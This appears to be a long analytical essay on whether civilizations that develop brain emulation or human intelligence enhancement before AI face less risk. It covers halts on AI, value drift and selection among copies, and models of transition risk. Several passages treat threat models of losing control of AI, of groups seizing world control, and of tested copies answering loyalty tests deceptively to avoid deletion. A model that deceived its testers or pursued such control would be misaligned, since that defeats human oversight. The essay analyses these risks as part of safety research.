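A civilization could also reverse the order on purpose. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But people can influence how fast each technology arrives, and perhaps which arrives first.

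*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes Bostrom's original passage on the order in which technologies should arrive. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early because it would help defend against dangerous nanotechnology. The main exception was if superintelligence ought to come from uploaded minds instead of AI, in which case it might be better to have nanotechnology first because it would make uploading much easier. The same principle therefore led to opposite orders, depending on whether AI or nanotechnology seemed the greater danger.

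Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. Some well-informed people think brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective because they could help humans keep up with AI, while others think they are obviously dangerous because companies or governments could use them to control people. Emulation research is similarly ambiguous, since knowing how brains learn might also help people build AI. Breeding is the least ambiguous route in this respect, because engineers would learn almost nothing from it about building AI.

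Nielsen is more hopeful than Bostrom about bans, which can be worth having even if they don't stop everyone. Even without an outright ban, opposition to nuclear power probably stopped or delayed some kinds of reactor by making them expensive to develop. Advanced chips might be easier to restrict than most technologies because one company, ASML, has a near-monopoly on the machines that print them. Nielsen thinks it could take others well over a decade to catch up.

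### Halting AI to make people smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed a version of this strategy for humanity. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book about superintelligence, they argue that governments should first shut down the companies building the most advanced AI and that society should then invest heavily in making people more intelligent. They consider enhancement the most promising of several paths but are very uncertain that it would work.

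Yudkowsky and Soares mainly doubt researchers' judgement. They think alignment may be solvable, but that today's researchers are too far from a solution to know whether they have one, much as alchemists could not tell a real understanding of metals from an exciting theory. Scientists usually learn by trying things and failing, but a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice their own errors reliably enough to succeed on the first try. They would also have ordinary human brains and emotions, so Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs are not.

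This is a reasonable argument for wanting better researchers, but the claim about reliability is a guess. Nobody has shown that very high intelligence prevents overconfidence. Einstein, for example, spent decades on a unified theory that did not work.

The plan also depends entirely on the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers could not win a race against AI companies, because they would need years or decades to work on the problem after growing up. Bostrom's doubt about bans applies strongly to this halt, because few technologies have had more commercial potential than AI.

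AI development might also halt before anyone has prepared to use the pause. In the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter whose company works on making many genetic edits at once admits that progress is slow. The commenter thinks alignment is most likely to come from smart people working on it now, but would still like a plan in case of a pause. That seems sensible, since enhancement research is cheap compared with AI and would have medical uses in any case.

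Other critics object to the goal itself. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* describes the proposal as a new form of eugenics and criticizes its supporters for still wanting superintelligence as soon as they can control it. Parents choosing among their own embryos is very different from a state sterilizing people, but the difference could be hard to maintain. A government that had stopped a valuable industry and needed a generation of geniuses before the halt gave way would have a strong motive to pressure parents. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably worry about a power grab. They would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in well-designed institutions. Slow enhancement is a safer way to guard against a power grab, but it prolongs the halt.

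### How long a halt could last

Suppose a halt collapses at a constant rate of *h* per year. The probability that it survives for *t* years is then

e^(−*h* × *t*).

A rate of 0.05 means a chance of collapse of just under 5% in any one year. At that rate, a halt lasts 25 years with probability 0.29 and 200 years with probability 0.00005. The waits below come from earlier estimates, with 15 years of research added where the plan needs it:

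| What the halt waits for | Years | Survival at 0.05 | Survival at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten generations of breeding, at 2 years each | 20 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Human children chosen as embryos now reach adulthood | 25 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| People from repeated selection grow up and do research | 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| A first human emulation, on a pessimistic schedule | 70 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Eight generations of human breeding | 200 | 0.00005 | 0.14 |

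The 25-year row shows the minimum halt for humans, because a halt of that length ends when the enhanced people are ready to start work. A halt would need a chance of collapse below 1.4% a year to have an even chance of lasting 50 years.

Nobody knows what the rate would be for AI, and the precedents are mixed. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, but it secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Nobody is known to have cloned a person in the 30 years since Dolly the sheep, although many laboratories could probably have tried. But cloning people has little commercial value, so AI would be harder to restrain.

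The rate would probably also change over time. It might fall as people got used to living without advanced AI. It might also rise, because computers and algorithms would keep improving for other purposes until a small group could secretly build what once took a large company. A halt that also restricted chips would slow this improvement, but it would delay emulation too, so it suits a civilization waiting for enhancement better than one waiting for emulation.

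The average collapse rate can be misleading for a population of civilizations. Suppose half of those that attempt a halt have a collapse rate of 0.05 per year and half have a rate of 0.001. At the average rate of 0.0255, a halt would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting 200 years. Yet about 41% of the halts would last that long, nearly all of them in the half with the lower rate. If civilizations differ this much, deliberate halts could reverse the order fairly often even though a typical civilization could not sustain one.

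## Whether emulated and enhanced minds would keep their makers' values

A civilization that reaches emulation or enhancement first, whether by luck or by halting AI, is much safer only if its new minds still want roughly what their makers wanted. The argument that emulations would keep these values assumes that a person's values reside in the brain, that a faithful copy of that brain has the same values, and that the copy and its successors go on acting on them. The essay *3. Uploading* states that a high-fidelity copy would have "all the same desires and drives as a human" and would be upset if people treated it as a slave, as would a member of almost any evolved intelligent species. An emulation that resents slavery has kept its values, but it may have good reason to turn on makers who enslave it.

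Few neuroscientists doubt that values depend on the brain, because damage to the brain can change them. People in the early stages of one form of frontotemporal dementia can lose much of their empathy while their memory stays fairly good. But what people do also depends on their circumstances. An official may be honest partly because colleagues are watching and the pay is adequate. An emulation that can copy itself, run faster than everyone it used to know and live without a body is in circumstances nobody has faced. Hanson suggested in 1994 that emulations might go crazy or become less and less able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, but no human lives long enough to test this.

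### How faithful a copy has to be

An emulation could be accurate enough to do paid work but not accurate enough to preserve the original's character. *Superintelligence 27* includes this among Bostrom's doubts about whether emulations would inherit their originals' values. A company could check within days whether a copied accountant still did the accounts correctly, but it might not learn for years whether she would still refuse to help with a fraud.

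Small chemical changes can alter what people want while leaving their skills and memories intact. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published a study of 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease. Of those taking dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain chemical dopamine, 17% had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the others. These problems often stop when doctors reduce the dose, which suggests that the drugs cause them. In a small experiment also published in 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin. The volunteers became less willing to approve of harming one person to save several others.

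Hormones and drugs also affect mood and memory. An underactive thyroid gland can make people depressed and apathetic, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories. The evidence about single genes is weaker. Researchers have linked a difference of one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, to differences in how people think, but a 2008 meta-analysis found little effect on most cognitive tests.

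Many people who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak, so an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably be coherent. That is more worrying than an emulation that talks nonsense, because testers would notice the nonsense right away. A coherent emulation might resemble a person who has taken the wrong drug for a long time, still recognizable and competent but with somewhat different desires. If every emulation ran on the same rules, the error would also shift all their desires in the same direction.

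Brown, quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute, says scientists have no agreed standard for a good enough copy, and warns that people could give up their health or agency to build a digital model that is not really them. One proposed criterion is that the emulation's activity should resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's. This is a weak test of character, because people differ so much in their memories and habits that a copy could easily pass while being noticeably crueller than the original. A stricter test would be whether friends and relatives could tell the two apart, but scanning destroys the brain, so they could compare the copy only with their memories of the original.

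Engineers might also train artificial networks to stand in for parts of the brain they did not understand. Training for good performance would make the emulation more capable, but it would replace some human ways of learning with different ones that were equally useful. Such a mind might match the original for half a minute and grow steadily less like it over the following months. The more gaps engineers filled this way, the less reason there would be to expect the emulation to keep the original's values.

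### Improving minds that nobody understands

Even an accurate copy may not stay unmodified for long. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that it is hard to improve one part at a time. Engineers could still improve an emulation as evolution would, by trying variations and keeping those that worked. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how they might give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, or alter their software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. The engineers would use the best performers as the template for the next round and delete the rest. Shulman expects most of the software changes to leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive, and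 the engineers would not need to understand why.

Values could drift because nobody knew why. A change that makes a copy better at mathematics may also make it slightly less compassionate, which a mathematics test would not reveal. Suppose that each change the engineers accept shifts compassion by a random amount with a standard deviation of *d*. After *k* changes, the standard deviation of the total shift is

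*d* × √*k*.

If *d* is 0.05 of the usual spread between people and the engineers accept 1,000 changes, the total shift will typically be about 1.6 times that spread, in either direction. But if compassion lowers test scores, so that the average accepted change reduces it by 0.005 of that spread, 1,000 changes will reduce it by five times the spread. Only about one person in 3.5 million is that far below average. These inputs are invented, but for any inputs, a consistent bias adds up while random changes partly cancel out.

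One remedy is to leave long gaps between rounds, so that the improved minds have time to work out how to change the search without changing their values. Another is to stop once the copies are only somewhat more intelligent than their originals. Both remedies fail if a rival goes faster. Engineers could also test the copies for compassion, but a copy that knows it will be deleted for a wrong answer has a strong motive to give the answer the engineers want, and each round would make the copies better at guessing it.

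The volunteers might also be a poor choice. Anyone who ran such a search on their own mind would have to accept creating and deleting many damaged versions of themselves. People who can accept that may not be the most careful about preserving values.

### Selection among copies

Even if every copy were perfect and nobody edited any of them, a civilization's values could still change quickly, because some people would copy themselves more than others. Accurate copying speeds this up, because a copy starts with exactly the same values as the original, whereas children only partly share their parents' values. Any values that lead people to make more copies would therefore spread undiluted.

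Hanson illustrates this with an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. If even a few lawyers think this way, they keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest level that any of them will accept. Copies of one person may then hold a large fraction of the jobs, and the dominant values soon become those of the few early emulations most willing to work for very little. Investors would speed this up by lending to capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because those people would be the most likely to repay.

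Ordinary reproduction can have a similar effect, but much more slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States whose families averaged nine children for a century. If such a group started as one person in a thousand, everyone else had two children per couple, and all children kept their parents' ways, the group would become a majority after 115 to 140 years. Emulations with a certain attitude would go from the same share to a majority in 20 months if they doubled in number every month while the rest doubled every two months. The whole population would have to grow about 2,000-fold in that time, so this could happen only once emulations were far cheaper than the first ones are likely to be.

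Hanson expects that in the long run selection will favour whatever produces the most wealth for buying more copies. People who are reluctant to copy themselves, or who do it just for company, would fall behind. Leisure would survive only to the extent that it makes people more productive. Fear of death would weaken, because people who think losing a copy is no worse than forgetting a party can take more profitable risks. The desire for children may be the hardest to change, even though children would be a poor investment.

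Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes such a society in detail. Its emulations "reject many of the values we hold dear", according to the book's website. Most are copies of about a thousand people, all very able and focused workaholics. At any one time, most are short-lived copies that do a task for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. They still fall in love, hope and get tired, and nearly all of them have personalities close to the normal human range. Selection could therefore transform a society's values even if every mind in it still seemed human.

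According to a 2016 review on the economics site Econlib, Hanson makes these people too much like ordinary humans. The reviewer asks why employers who can choose a tiny number of people to copy wouldn't choose the most "robot-like", who have little personal life and serve without complaint. The criticism seems fair, though creative and managerial jobs might go to more independent people.

Bostrom has a bleaker worry, which *Superintelligence 18* summarizes. If consciousness and enjoyable experiences don't help minds earn wages, competition might eventually remove them and leave an advanced civilization with nobody to benefit from it. Choosing among unedited people could not do this, since all of them are presumably conscious. That would take extensive editing and competition intense enough to reward it.

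### Holding values steady

Copying also offers a way to stop values from changing. Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state and testing its copies exhaustively, with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Once the testers trust the saved state, they can make any number of copies from it. Each copy works for a short time, and a fresh one replaces it before its values can drift. If the copies willingly accept being replaced, Shulman calls the group a superorganism, because its members sacrifice themselves for shared aims much as worker bees do.

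A government could staff its police and army with loyal copies of emulated minds, or even assign a copy to watch each resident. Two states that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams into each other's territory and reset the inspectors regularly, so that they could report violations but pass on nothing else they had learned. Such arrangements might enforce a ban on dangerous technology, or on the reckless copying that changes a society's values.

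Resetting a copy erases what it has learned since its state was saved. If a fresh copy needs two hours of briefing and works an eight-hour day before its reset, it loses a quarter of its working time. Resetting it after 40 hours would reduce the loss to 5% but give its values five times as long to drift. No briefing can replace years of research experience. Operators could save a new state whenever a copy had learned something valuable, but that state would also include anything else the experience had changed, so they would have to repeat the loyalty tests.

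Hanson makes a related objection in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind, and the single version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. Hanson also notes that organisms and firms share values much more closely than species and nations do, and concludes that contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits more cheaply.

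This argument is convincing for an economy, where less loyal but more inventive competitors would win. It is less convincing for a small force of guards and inspectors, whose work changes slowly and whose reliability may be very valuable. But guards who never change will defend whatever they believed when their state was saved. Shulman acknowledges that the same methods could protect a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

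Resets also require enormous numbers of short-lived people to accept deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which slightly more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought they die. A superorganism would probably recruit from those who think they survive, or who care more about a cause than about surviving, so its members would already differ from the population they came from.

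### What selection for intelligence also changes

An enhanced child's values develop from genes, upbringing and culture, as other children's do, rather than being copied from someone. Selecting for intelligence could also change people's characters, because many genetic variants affect more than one trait. Geneticists measure this overlap with a genetic correlation, which runs from −1, when the same variants have opposite effects on two traits, to 1, when they have matching effects.

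A 2018 genetic study of intelligence in about 270,000 people, by Jeanne Savage and colleagues, found genetic correlations of about −0.2 with schizophrenia, about −0.3 with depressive symptoms, and between −0.3 and −0.4 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Variants that raise test scores therefore tend to go with a lower risk of all three. The correlation with autism was positive, between 0.2 and 0.3. Similar studies find a correlation of about −0.2 with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood.

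If selection raises intelligence by *G* standard deviations, the expected shift in another trait, also in standard deviations, is

*G* × *r* × √(*h*₂ / *h*₁),

where *r* is the genetic correlation, *h*₁ is the heritability of intelligence and *h*₂ is the heritability of the other trait. Suppose that intelligence has a heritability of 0.5 and neuroticism 0.4. A gain of 7 IQ points, roughly what the best commercial predictor promises from ten embryos, would lower neuroticism by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. A gain of 45 points would lower it by about half a standard deviation, so the average person would be calmer than 70% of people today.

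The effect on diagnoses could be larger. Suppose autism affects the 1% of people with the strongest underlying tendency, this tendency has a heritability of 0.8, and the genetic correlation is 0.2. The 7-point gain would raise the share to about 1.4%, and the 45-point gain to about 6%. With a correlation of −0.2, the larger gain would reduce schizophrenia from 1% to about 0.1%. These figures suggest that strong selection would noticeably change a population's temperament, although diagnoses don't measure values. A calmer population might worry less about dangers such as AI.

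The side effects also depend on whether the breeders' score is based on test results or on years of schooling. In 2021 Perline Demange and colleagues separated the genetic influences on schooling into those shared with performance on cognitive tests and the rest. The rest made up 57% of the genetic influence on schooling and was associated with a higher risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Choosing embryos for schooling could therefore raise the risk of schizophrenia, while choosing them for test scores would lower it.

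Genetic correlations can change under strong selection, so animal experiments are a useful check. In 2014 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that guppies bred for large brains, though not for boldness, explored an unfamiliar tank more than small-brained ones and released less of the stress hormone cortisol when confined.

Human values also change a great deal without any selection. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Genes can't have changed much in those 63 years. The side effects of a 7-point gain would be tiny compared with that shift in values, and enhanced children would probably share their parents' values about as much as other children do.

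A ruler could also deliberately select for character, and might well want subjects who were obedient as well as clever. Selection would not guarantee that any one child was obedient. If breeding raised a child's expected obedience by two standard deviations and the usual spread remained, about one child in 44 would still be less obedient than today's average. But the population would be much more obedient overall, and the few rebels would have little support.

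### Whose values, and whether they are good

Even perfect inheritance would preserve only the values of the people someone chose to copy. Hanson thinks that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost all jobs if scanning remained expensive or computers were already cheap. The first volunteers would have to accept the destruction of their brains, and Hanson suggests that many of them might be people whose bodies had been frozen after death, so they would hardly be a representative sample. If one of them took control and kept their values perfectly, the values of nearly everyone else would still not be passed on.

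A representative sample could have bad values too. *Superintelligence 27* summarizes Bostrom's doubt that human nature is a desirable template, since humans are often not very nice. In the comments, one reader suggests elephants as a safer model because they are intelligent and neither hunt nor make war. Another replies that elephants kill hundreds of people a year. Other civilizations would start from very different templates. If a species' adults routinely ate their rivals' young, more accurate emulations would preserve that behaviour more faithfully and be more dangerous to the species' neighbours.

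Preserving a species' values can also stop them from improving. If Americans had fixed their values in 1958, they would have kept a view of marriage that nearly all Americans now reject. Hanson thinks people are too quick to recoil from a future of emulations, and in a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he compares them to parents who disown their children for betraying "key parental values". The comparison works for emulations that change their minds after long thought, but less well for selection among copies. If people who value leisure or children make fewer copies of themselves, those values become rarer without anyone being persuaded to give them up.

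### A closer starting point than AI

Defenders of emulation can accept all these problems and still argue that emulations start with much better values than de novo AI. Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs" because they have human values, though according to the transcript, a picture of marching soldiers accompanied this point. The makers of an emulation have to preserve values that are already there, while developers of de novo AI have to get the right values into a system that begins with none. An emulation that loses some of its values may still care about people to some extent, which would be far better than extinction. However, a corrupted human mind might want people to suffer, whereas an indifferent AI might kill them because they were in the way.

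A sceptical 2026 assessment of emulation disputed that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than AI. Developers can see far more of a language model's internal workings than of a person's, and by the time emulation is possible, they will have put much more effort into designing, aligning and testing AI. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers who want to know more can interview living people instead of destructively scanning their brains.

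Some of this advantage comes from practice. An emulation is also software, and its operators could record every simulated neuron, but at first they would have little experience interpreting the recordings. A language model that can describe what people value may not have the same motives, whereas a faithful copy of a kind person would be kind from the start.

The sceptics have a stronger case against turning an emulation into a superintelligence. Ordinary drugs can already change what people want, and making someone vastly more intelligent would be a far larger intervention in a brain that nobody designed or fully understands. Engineers might find it easier to predict the effects of changing an AI whose structure they had chosen. An unmodified emulation is the most likely to keep the original's values, but it is no more intelligent than the original.

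## Building artificial intelligence after emulation or enhancement

Even if emulated minds kept their makers' values perfectly, their civilization could still build de novo AI. The computers that ran the emulations could also run AI, and some of the emulations would be skilled programmers. If AI arrives later, in a second transition, reaching emulation first may only postpone the alignment problem. Eth thinks a second transition is likely because de novo AI would ultimately be more powerful than emulations. Engineers can adjust an emulation, but the structure of the brain limits how far and how quickly they can improve it.

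The delay between emulation and AI could be short. If emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster than biological brains and needed a century of work to build AI, they would finish in about five weeks of outside time. Postponing AI therefore helps only if the emulations use the interval to make it safer.

### Why emulations might handle AI better

*Superintelligence 27* summarizes several reasons Bostrom gives to expect a safer second transition. One is that emulations would be fast and numerous, so the arrival of AI would seem less explosive to them. If a new AI took a week to go from harmless to dangerous, emulations running a thousand times faster than human overseers would have about 19 years of subjective time to notice and respond.

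Control is also probably easier when the overseers are nearly as intelligent as the system. Copies of very able people, perhaps slightly improved, would narrow the gap in intelligence. Bostrom doesn't put much weight on speed and numbers alone, because that gap could still be wide. Nineteen years is plenty of time to find a mistake that a good engineer could recognize, but it wouldn't help overseers find one that no human-level mind could see.

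The last reason is that a lead over rivals gives the emulations time to work on alignment. If the leading group is six months ahead in emulation and its emulations run 100,000 times faster than brains, they have 50,000 subjective years before anyone catches up. If the group uses its lead to take control of the world, they have no deadline.

Bostrom concludes that emulation would probably make the later AI transition safer, but that the total risk is unclear because the civilization must also survive the arrival of emulation. Corrupted copies or a permanent dictatorship could ruin the civilization before anyone built AI. *Superintelligence 27* notes that emulation could arrive unusually abruptly, though some people hope it would be gradual. An abrupt arrival seems plausible because a nearly correct emulation may be useless, while a correct one can do a professional's job. Fixing the last error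 could therefore give a project a workforce that it can copy at will.

Bostrom thinks promoting emulation is most attractive to someone who is very pessimistic about humans aligning AI and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. Such a person would also not be too worried about neuromorphic AI, the second transition from emulation to AI, or a world of many competing powers.

### Eth's case for emulation first

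Eth is more favourable to emulation. It would avoid the need to specify values such as fairness and happiness in a form that a machine could use, which Eth considers a Herculean task. Eth also expects mistakes in emulation to do less damage, because brains tolerate small faults and psychiatrists have experience recognizing antisocial people. The claim about small faults is too optimistic, given how easily some drugs change what people want. But Eth adds that even a dangerous emulation would have only human ability, and none of the seven billion people already alive had taken over the world. People could probably stop a rogue emulation in time, whereas the first de novo AI might be far more capable than anyone trying to stop it.

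Eth thinks the larger risk is what the emulations then do about AI. Early on, the public would debate whom to copy, and Eth expects it to choose people more ethical than average. Eth also draws on Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which emulations are smarter, more patient and less error-prone than most people today, and probably better at coordinating and preparing for disasters. Emulations with these traits should be less likely to get alignment wrong and more likely to agree not to build an unsafe AI. If even they failed, biological humans would have been even less likely to succeed.

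Emulations could also be useful teachers. In some approaches to alignment, an AI learns values by observing people and getting their feedback. Emulations thinking a thousand times faster could provide a thousand times as much feedback in the same period. Another proposal connects an AI to a person's brain, so that the person supplies the wishes and the AI works out how to satisfy them. A biological person would slow the pair down, and a biological brain would be much harder to connect to an AI than a simulated one. But more feedback doesn't help much when an AI does work that its teachers can't evaluate.

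Eth acknowledges a conflict within the argument. Hanson's emulations live in a much more competitive economy than today's, where firms might treat safeguards as a luxury and employers would choose whom to copy by profitability rather than virtue. That society would also take time to form, because emulations would have to become cheaper than human workers and the economy would have to settle down, all without anyone using the extra labour to build AI. Some of Eth's evidence for the good character of emulations therefore comes from a society that might never have time to form.

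Working emulations would also make neuromorphic AI easier to build, since researchers could study a brain as software. Eth replies that intelligent emulations might see the danger and wait for de novo AI instead, and that they could develop it quickly enough to lose little by waiting. That is possible, but every group that has emulations would have to hold back.

### How much of a lead emulation would give

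A careful group can take its time only if it stays ahead of the careless ones. In the 2008 exchange collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson doubts that any group would stay far ahead, because information leaks and the first team to make an accurate emulation might not be the first to sell one or make it cheap. A leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but it could not exclude everyone else.

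Shulman replied that copying changes this. A project could copy a few experts who shared an ideology and soon have millions of workers with identical aims, who could buy up computers in several countries. Companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months, which might be long enough for this. Hanson answered that profit-seeking projects would choose people to copy for their sanity and earning power, not their loyalty, and that copies might quarrel as twins do. Hanson is probably right about companies, but a government that feared its rivals could put loyalty first.

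Shulman's scenario isn't necessarily reassuring about AI. In it, a researcher could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a biological brain. Shulman asked whether a team of these copies could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. The team could spend the month on alignment instead, but if a rival had the same technology, the less careful team would probably build its AI first.

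These examples all assume that emulations are fast and affordable. Thinking for a century in eight hours requires about 110,000 times normal speed, while the first emulations might run at five times. At that speed, a six-month lead gives each emulation two and a half years of thought rather than 50,000. If each one used 20,000 chips at $2 an hour, a hundred of them would cost about $17.5 billion over the six months. Human professionals could supply the same number of hours for about a fortieth of the price. Some problems need one mind to think for a long time, but a rival with $17.5 billion could hire many people, so emulation at these prices would give its makers hardly any lead.

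Cheaper computers would weaken this objection, but they might arrive too late. On these figures, an hour of emulated thought costs $8,000. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would take about 11 years to fall to a professional's rate of $200. AI probably needs far less computing power, so it would become affordable much sooner. A civilization that built AI during those years would be AI-first, because its few emulations could not have shaped how AI arrived. The cost of emulation is therefore mainly a reason to expect few emulation-first civilizations. In any that did exist, emulations would have become cheap enough, or powerful enough in some other way, for Bostrom's advantages to apply.

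### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

Enhancement could also make AI safer, or it could just make AI arrive sooner. Bostrom points out that if enhancement sped up everything equally, the same events would happen in the same order, but earlier. Suppose that, at the present pace, building AI would take 20 years and learning to align it would take 30. If enhanced researchers did both three times as fast, AI would arrive in about 7 years and alignment in 10, which is still too late. In this example, alignment would come first only if enhancement sped it up more than 1.5 times as much as it sped up building AI.

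Bostrom thinks enhancement would probably help alignment more than AI development, because alignment depends on foresight and theory, while AI developers can learn more from trial and error. More intelligent people may also be quicker to see that alignment matters. If IQ follows a bell curve and everyone's rose by 7 points, the number of people above 130 would nearly triple, while the number above 160 would rise about six and a half times. Alignment would therefore gain more from the same enhancement if it depends on rarer ability than building AI does.

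In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to enhance human intelligence, argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the danger from AI. He uses a "reversal test", which Bostrom helped to devise. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest. Benson-Tilsen also expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AI, since millions of geniuses could work on problems such as curing diseases without it. AI developers might also find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were plainly cleverer and better informed than they were.

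The enhancement might have to be extreme. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen argues that creating AI safely will probably require solving philosophical problems that today's population can't solve in the time available. Benson-Tilsen's goal is to create many people seven standard deviations (105 IQ points) above average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. If the gains never shrank, repeated embryo selection would need nine or ten rounds to get there with Shulman and Bostrom's ideal predictor, or about 15 with one that captures 19% of the variation.

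*HIA and X-risk part 2* collects the arguments on the other side. Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe all of them but says that some give "real pause". One is that regulation depends less on new ideas than on explaining, negotiating and waiting for people to change their minds, and that most of those people are already alive and will never be enhanced. In the example above, a treaty that took 15 years to negotiate would come five years before AI at the present pace, but eight years after it if enhancement brought AI forward to year 7.

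Enhancement might also give the biggest boost to theoretical AI research, which is hard for governments to police because it doesn't need large data centres. Companies that train the largest systems would offer enhanced people high salaries, and some might rush to finish their systems before those people could interfere. Alignment research is hard to divide among many workers because each researcher has to understand most of the known obstacles before making progress. Many moderately bright recruits would therefore help AI development more than alignment.

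Benson-Tilsen also answers the reversal test by arguing that the present level of intelligence might be the safest in the short run. Institutions have adapted to people as they are now, and any rapid change would disrupt the ones that restrain dangerous research. This is a good reason to enhance people slowly, though a civilization already close to building AI may not be able to.

Wisdom may not rise with IQ. A commenter on the essay observes that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. This is only weak evidence about their judgement, since most of them don't work on any other particular problem either, but it does count against the hope that sufficiently clever people will see the danger and act without further persuasion. In *New cause area*, a post from March 2026, Benson-Tilsen still thought enhancement would reduce the risk but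 was not sure.

Most of the objections apply to a civilization like ours, where AI companies already exist and enhanced children would grow up during a race to build AI. A species that bred itself for intelligence before it had computers would have no AI companies to recruit its smartest members and no rivals trying to finish first. Its lawmakers would be enhanced as well as its engineers, and its institutions would have had centuries to adapt. Such a civilization would have a better chance of building AI safely than humanity would if it began enhancing people now, unless its breeders had selected for technical ability at the expense of caution.

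### When the extra transition is worth the risk

Suppose a civilization that builds AI first loses control with probability *a*. If it reaches emulation first, it faces a risk *e* from the emulations themselves and, if it survives that, a risk *b* from the AI it builds later. It gets through both with probability (1 − *e*) × (1 − *b*), so its total risk is

*e* + (1 − *e*) × *b*.

Emulation first is safer only if this is less than *a*, which means

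*b* < (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

If *a* is one third, which is Soares's figure, and *e* is 0.1, which is an invented one, then *b* must be below about 0.26. Emulations would have to reduce the later risk from AI by more than a fifth just to make up for the danger they introduced.

The table gives the value that *b* must stay below for other invented inputs:

| Emulation risk *e* | If *a* is 0.1 | If *a* is 1/3 | If *a* is 0.9 |
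|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | never safer | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | never safer | 0.05 | 0.86 |

Someone who gives AI-first civilizations a 90% chance of disaster should welcome emulation even if it is quite dangerous and helps only slightly with AI, but someone who puts the chance at 10% should avoid emulation unless it is very safe. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Eth could come from different estimates of *a*, even if they agreed completely about emulations.

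The formula treats every failure as equally bad. But if the emulations' values drifted and they still cared somewhat about other people, that might be only half as bad as extinction. Counting that outcome as half a failure, and ignoring any further harm from later AI, reduces the contribution of an *e* of 0.2 to 0.1. With *a* at one third, this raises the limit on *b* from 0.17 to 0.29.

The same inequality works for enhancement, with *e* as the risk from the enhanced people. They are born into families and grow up slowly, so this risk is probably small. If it is 0.02, *b* has to be below 0.32, nearly as high as *a*. Whether the inequality holds then depends almost entirely on whether smarter people make AI safer or more dangerous.

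### The effect across many civilizations

If a share *s* of civilizations is emulation-first and the rest are AI-first, the overall loss rate is

(1 − *s*) × *a* + *s* × (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *b*).

Suppose a tenth of civilizations are emulation-first, *a* is one third, *e* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.15. An emulation-first civilization then has a total risk of 23.5%, almost ten percentage points below the AI-first rate. But the loss rate across all civilizations falls only from 33.3% to about 32.3%, because the other nine tenths still face the AI-first rate.

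With *a* and *e* unchanged, the number lost out of 10,000 civilizations would be:

| Emulation-first share | If *b* is 0 | If *b* is 0.15 | If *b* is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| 1% | 3,310 | 3,324 | 3,337 |
| 10% | 3,100 | 3,235 | 3,370 |
| 25% | 2,750 | 3,088 | 3,425 |
| 50% | 2,167 | 2,842 | 3,517 |

In the last column, emulation makes AI slightly safer but still increases the losses, because a *b* of 0.3 is above the limit of 0.26. If only a tenth of all civilizations took the emulation-first route, it could save at most a tenth of those that would otherwise fail, even if it carried no risk at either stage. The order of arrival can therefore greatly change one civilization's risk but barely change the total losses.

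These inputs are all illustrative, and using Soares's guess for *a*, the AI-first rate, is not quite right because the guess is already an average over every ordering. If a tenth of civilizations are emulation-first with a total risk of 23.5%, the AI-first rate has to be about 34.4% for the average to be one third. If half of civilizations are emulation-first, the AI-first rate has to be about 43%.

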